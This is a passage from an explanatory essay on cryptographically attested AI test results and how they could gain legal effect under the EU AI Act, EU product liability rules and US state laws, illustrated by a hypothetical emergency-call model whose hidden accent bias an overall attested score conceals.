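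METR and Anthropic have had similar disagreements over the danger of AI systems automating research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In both cases METR questioned the inferences drawn from the evidence, and a digital signature cannot establish that an inference is sound.

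A weakness of human review is that readers have to trust the reviewer. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, though it removed nothing. Their engagement began before 15 October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Such access is almost the opposite of a test in a trusted execution environment, since the company shows the reviewers its secrets and relies on them to keep those secrets.

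Greater access did not make the evidence public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. If METR published a cryptographic hash of the withheld files, a regulator who later obtained them could confirm that they were the ones METR had seen.

### A padlock for AI tests

The best argument for attestation is that it removes doubt about what a developer ran without making anyone disclose a secret. The doubt has some basis. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions, and Schnabl and colleagues add that staff can mix up results or release the wrong version by accident. With a properly attested test, the auditor can reuse its questions, the developer keeps its weights private, and a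 regulator who trusts the hardware can check the result without trusting either of them.

Critics can reply that a cryptographic seal makes a weak test look authoritative. Trask and colleagues hope for an equivalent of the padlock that browsers show beside a web address, but that padlock means only that the connection is encrypted, and fraudulent sites can have one too. Google removed it from Chrome in 2023 because many people thought it meant a site was trustworthy. Developers would also have a reason to attest the tests their models pass most easily.

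This is a stronger argument against a simple badge than against attestation, because hiding how somebody ran a weak test doesn't make the test any better. Liang and colleagues warn that their certificates are evidence about one specific property, not a broader guarantee of safety. A label could make this plain by giving the name of the test, the number of questions and the number of times the developer had tried it, as in "Toxic answers to 12 of 500 prompts, third attempt." Readers would be much less likely to mistake that label for a promise of safety than they would a padlock symbol.

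## How AI assurance evidence could gain legal effect

Suppose a developer sells software that listens to calls to a fire brigade and decides which ones need an engine at once. The developer says that in a test before release, the software's model, M, sent fewer than 2 per cent of urgent calls to the slow queue. As evidence, it has a signed report from a trusted execution environment. The report contains the hash values of the model and the test, and the resulting score.

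No law in the European Union or the United States appears to give an attestation report about an AI system a legal effect of its own, so a court would weigh it like other electronic evidence. But the EU's AI Act, its new product liability rules and several American statutes attach legal consequences to tests, records or recognised frameworks. An attestation could help a developer meet the conditions in these laws, but it could also help the developer's opponents.

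### One European standard so far

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software for credit scoring and for sorting emergency calls. Articles 8 to 15 set out these requirements, which cover areas such as risk management, data, logging and accuracy. Under Article 40, authorities and courts presume that a system meets them if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard written at the Commission's request. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it reviews each finished standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal if the assessment is positive. The presumption begins only when the reference is published. It covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, a limit the Commission repeats in its request to the standards bodies.

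The standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Partly because of the delay, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency calls, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

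The first standard, EN 18286, gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for setting up and maintaining a quality management system. It therefore concerns how a firm organises its work, and following it would not create a presumption that any particular model had passed a test.

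Even the presumption for quality management could be challenged, because that duty is in Article 17 and Article 40 mentions only the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and the rules for general-purpose models. The 2026 amendment refers to a presumption for both groups of high-risk duties, so its drafters evidently thought that standards could cover Article 17 too, but an opponent could still rely on the original wording.

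Makers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, can't yet use a harmonised standard, because the Commission had not requested one by October 2026. They can follow a code of practice to show compliance, but under the 2026 regulation, codes do not create a presumption of conformity. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for these models on 2 August 2026 (Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026)).

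Cryptographic evidence could gain legal effect through a future standard. If a standard on testing accepted attested tests, a developer that followed it would benefit from the presumption for whatever the standard covered. The developer would still have to show that it had followed the standard.

The Act also has presumptions of compliance that don't need an AI standard. Under Article 42, for example, a system is presumed to meet a requirement on suitable data if the developer trained and tested it on data reflecting the setting where people will use it. A training-run certificate alone could not show that the training recordings came from, say, Swedish fire brigades.

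The 2026 regulation added a stronger shortcut for cybersecurity. A high-risk system that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products, is deemed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are also at an early stage. The first was published on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

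### Signed test reports and six months of logs

Two of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems already come close to the claim about model M. Article 9 requires developers to test before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so they must choose the threshold before they know the score. The technical documentation must contain "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons".

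An ink signature would probably satisfy that rule, but a trusted timestamp on the threshold and on the test's hash value, obtained before the test, would be much better proof that nobody changed the threshold afterwards. Because the rule includes the word "all", a developer that ran the test five times and filed only the best report would arguably break it. The authority would then have a legal reason to ask for the other four.

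Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically, so that people can trace dangerous situations and substantial changes. Article 19 requires the provider (the developer) to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and the organisation using the system has a similar duty. Neither article requires hash values, signatures or other protection against tampering. A logging standard still in development could add these protections.

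The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with the ten years for which the developer must keep the technical documentation and the three years an injured person has to sue under the new product liability rules. After seven months, a developer could have lawfully deleted its record of a disputed call while keeping an attested test report in its own favour. Chaining the log's entries would not prevent this, because it does not oblige anyone to keep them.

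### Who checks the test before release

For most of the uses listed in the Act, including emergency calls, Article 43 lets the developer assess its own system and sign a declaration of conformity without outside review. A maker of biometric systems can do the same only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an assessor designated by a public authority.

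A notified body may examine the training and test data and run its own tests. It can demand access to the model's weights only if other reasonable means of checking have failed. Attested tests could make such demands rarer, because they can be run without showing the assessor the weights.

The 2026 regulation also has the Commission, rather than the firm, choose the notified body when a firm builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs an outside assessment. The firm still pays. Utah's certificate authorities and American merchants, by contrast, chose the assessors they paid. Taking that choice away from the firm removes an assessor's main reason to be lenient, although the fire-brigade software would not benefit, because its developer does its own assessment.

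An attestation covers exactly one version of a model's weights, but Article 43 requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification. After a small update, the developer's declaration would remain valid even though the model's hash no longer matched the one in the test report.

### The new product liability rules

Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for injury, damage to private property and loss of private data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, so a rejected loan applicant could not use it.

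The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Since she can rarely look inside the software, the directive gives her some help:

- If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.
- If the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes a defect.
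- The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If the case is so technical that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption, and an attestation would be ordinary evidence for doing so. Under the directive, passing a test or following a standard creates no presumption of safety. The court may also require disclosure in an easily understandable form, so the developer may have to explain its hash values as well as disclose them.

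A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though countries may restrict this defence. A passed test is poor proof of this, because a defect that one firm's test missed may still have been discoverable. A timestamped test that shows early signs of the defect would defeat the defence.

### American defences for firms that follow a framework

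A few American states reward firms for following recognised practices. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans AI made for certain purposes, such as to incite self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A firm is not liable if it discovered the violation itself through testing, or if it discovered the violation through an internal review and substantially complied with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or a similar one. The state's attorney general, who alone can sue, may demand the metrics the firm uses to evaluate its system.

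An attested test with a trusted timestamp would fit the testing defence well because it could show that the firm found the problem in March, before the attorney general's letter in May. It would help much less with the defence based on NIST's framework. That framework is a voluntary list of good practices with no pass mark, so a court would need evidence about the whole firm to decide whether it had "substantially" complied.

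Utah's digital signature law failed for lack of users, but the state now has a narrower rule for mental health chatbots. Since 2025, a supplier has had a defence to certain professional licensing charges if it filed a written policy with the state and followed it. The policy must cover testing before release, and the supplier must keep records of the underlying model and its training data. The state's copy already proves what the policy said, and attested tests could help prove that the supplier followed it.

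Colorado's 2024 AI Act contained a defence similar to the one in Texas, but the legislature postponed the Act before it took effect. Unlike Washington's law on payment-card data, none of these statutes makes a certificate sufficient by itself.

### A detector that was 98 per cent accurate

A developer that publishes a test score also risks liability if the claim is misleading. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business claims, settled with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. According to the commission, independent testing found the detector 53 per cent accurate on general text, because the model worked well only on academic writing. The order bars Workado from making such claims without competent and reliable evidence.

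Suppose Workado had held a genuine attestation of a 98 per cent score on academic essays. Its advertisement would still have been misleading, because customers would have expected the figure to apply to their own blog posts and emails. The attestation would even have helped the commission by identifying the test the company had used.

Attestation would have addressed the problem more directly in another settlement from that year. The Georgia Tech Research Corporation paid $875,000, without admitting liability, over allegations that included giving the Defense Department a false cybersecurity score. The Justice Department alleged that the score of 98 was for a "fictitious" environment rather than any system that handled the defence data. If the Defense Department had been able to compare the hash values of the tested system with those of the one in use, it could have noticed the difference.

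Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has prohibited materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from frontier models. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An attested test could support that defence, provided the developer had not ignored other, worse results.

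### Model M and the kitchen fire

Test E consists of 1,000 recorded calls that all needed a fire engine immediately. Model M sent 12 of them, or 1.2 per cent, to the slow queue, so its error rate was below the 2 per cent threshold, T. The developer releases the software on 10 January 2028. In March, Karin, who speaks with a strong foreign accent, calls to report a fire in her kitchen, and M puts her call in the slow queue. She has been badly burned by the time a dispatcher notices nine minutes later.

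The attested score is correct. But M misjudged 8 of the 40 test calls from people with strong accents, or 20 per cent, and only 4 of the other 960, or 0.4 per cent. The report does not show this difference because the trusted execution environment released only the overall score.

| Part of the claim | What the attestation settles | What an opponent may still want to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| "Model M" | Which weights the test used | Whether the fire brigade's server ran the same weights in March |
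| "scored below threshold T" | The overall score, if the chip and the scoring program were sound | The result for each call, and when the developer chose T |
| "on test E" | Which file of recordings the test used | The recordings, and how well they represent real callers |
| "before release" | Nothing, unless the report has a trusted timestamp | The release date and any earlier attempts |

The developer built M on its own general-purpose model, so the AI Office, not a national authority, would investigate. The developer must demonstrate on request that the system meets the Act's requirements. To impose a fine, however, the AI Office must first send the developer its preliminary findings and then adopt a decision establishing the violation.

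The AI Office can investigate beyond the attested score. Under the 2026 regulation, its officials can enter the developer's premises in the EU, copy data, question staff and seal records. It can also order the developer to provide access to the system, explain it and preserve documents, and can appoint outside experts. It may therefore obtain the 1,000 individual results, discover the 20 per cent error rate and ask why the developer released the software anyway. If the developer replies that M works equally well for all callers, it can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for giving misleading information.

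Karin has none of these powers when she sues for damages. She must prove her burns, a defect and the link between them. She does not have to prove that the test was false, and would probably be wise not to try. Her lawyer could present the delayed call and a linguist's opinion that the software handles accents badly, and ask the court to order disclosure of the results for each call. If the developer refused, the court would presume a defect. If it complied, the results would be her best evidence. The hash values would then help her, because the developer could not replace the file of recordings unnoticed.

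Karin could also argue that M broke the AI Act's rules on accuracy and data. These rules would probably count as mandatory safety requirements, so proof of a breach would create a presumption of defect. The developer might reply that the dispatcher should have noticed sooner. The court would need the log of the call to decide that, but the developer and the fire brigade may have deleted it after six months. The presumption for withheld evidence would not clearly apply, because the directive covers only evidence that the manufacturer still has.

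The developer would also benefit from the eIDAS presumptions about origin, integrity and date if it added a qualified seal and a qualified timestamp to the test report. Karin could accept all of these presumptions, since her case concerns the 40 calls.

In an American federal court, the developer could probably authenticate the report with a technician's written certificate. Karin would obtain the individual results through pre-trial discovery. If the developer offered M's output to prove a disputed fact without calling an expert witness, proposed Rule 707 might require the developer to show that the method was reliable.

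### A common format for the evidence

The AI Office could compare attested tests from different developers more easily if they came in the same format. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) adapts OSCAL, a NIST format that American cloud providers use to document their security for federal customers. It adds 16 properties, including the metric, the threshold, the reason for choosing that threshold and what happens if the system fails. During training, the paper's software runs the checks, computes hash values of the data and weights, and writes the results to a file that other programs can read.

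The first trial used a credit-scoring model and a well-known dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. The model passed four of five checks. It failed on age, where the ratio between the outcomes of different age groups was 0.286, below the minimum of 0.50. The software recorded this failure, which a developer writing its own report by hand might have been tempted to omit, and opened a repair task. A correction for gender bias did not fix the age problem, which remained on file for the next round.

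The gender check shows the limits of a common format. The results give a ratio of 0.818 between men and women, just above the minimum of 0.80. But the paper's breakdown gives rates of 35.16 per cent for women and 27.68 per cent for men, a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. These rates appear to count bad credit risks. Counting good risks gives a ratio of about 0.90, which would pass. A court would have to know which outcome the developer had counted, and it could not learn this from a hash value of the results file.

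The second trial used a model that identifies 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. The format's developers downloaded this model, as a hospital might, instead of training it, and the software produced 37 results for different groups of patients. The developers classify the model among the uses listed in the AI Act itself, but medical devices generally belong to the product group, whose rules start in August 2028.

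The evidence file contains hash values, but the paper does not describe a signature or an outside timestamp. Without them, a developer could repeat the training and replace the entire file. Both would be easy to add. Cilla Ugarte founded the company that maintains the software, but the code is public and others can test it. The trials did not include language models. Ugarte and colleagues acknowledge that authorities would still have to recognise the format.

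AI agents would need a more complicated format, because several protected environments may each produce an attestation report. Forough and colleagues describe attestation as "raw material" for audit evidence. They find no broadly established framework that combines the available hardware protections into a complete system for agents, and they list alignment with the AI Act among the open problems. If the fire brigade's software passed each call through three attested agents, for example, someone would still have to show that the three reports concerned the same call.

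### A presumption now, or free weighing

Supporters of a legal presumption can argue that developers will not pay for attested tests without some benefit. A narrow presumption would also save time. If the court had to accept that M scored 1.2 per cent on test E until Karin showed otherwise, both sides could spend their money on the question of accents instead of on experts in chip security. EU law already creates a similar presumption for qualified seals. A presumption would also lead courts in different countries to treat the same report the same way.

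The main objection to the presumption is that it would depend on technology that researchers keep breaking. TEE.fail showed that physical access to a server can be enough to forge a report. The developer usually controls the server or hires the company that does. Karin has no access to it, so she would have to rebut the presumption with evidence that only her opponent could collect.

The technology is also not yet in routine use. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18 per cent of organisations were using confidential computing in production and another 57 per cent were testing it. Legislators who fixed the conditions now might repeat Utah's mistake of writing one design into law too early.

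The EU could avoid that by leaving the details to a harmonised standard, which is easier to revise than a statute. But standards bodies would then decide what counts as adequate proof, and outsiders find it hard to follow their work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 for more transparency in how these bodies develop the AI standards. A standard written largely by developers might accept the tests that are cheapest for them.

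For now, free weighing is the better choice because it already lets a developer use a good attestation. Two judges may treat the same report differently, but this uncertainty is still a small problem because so few attested tests exist. A presumption limited to the score would become reasonable if an independent body ran the test and the law entitled the other side to the individual results. Without those results, Karin would be in as weak a position as Seema Misra was against the Post Office.
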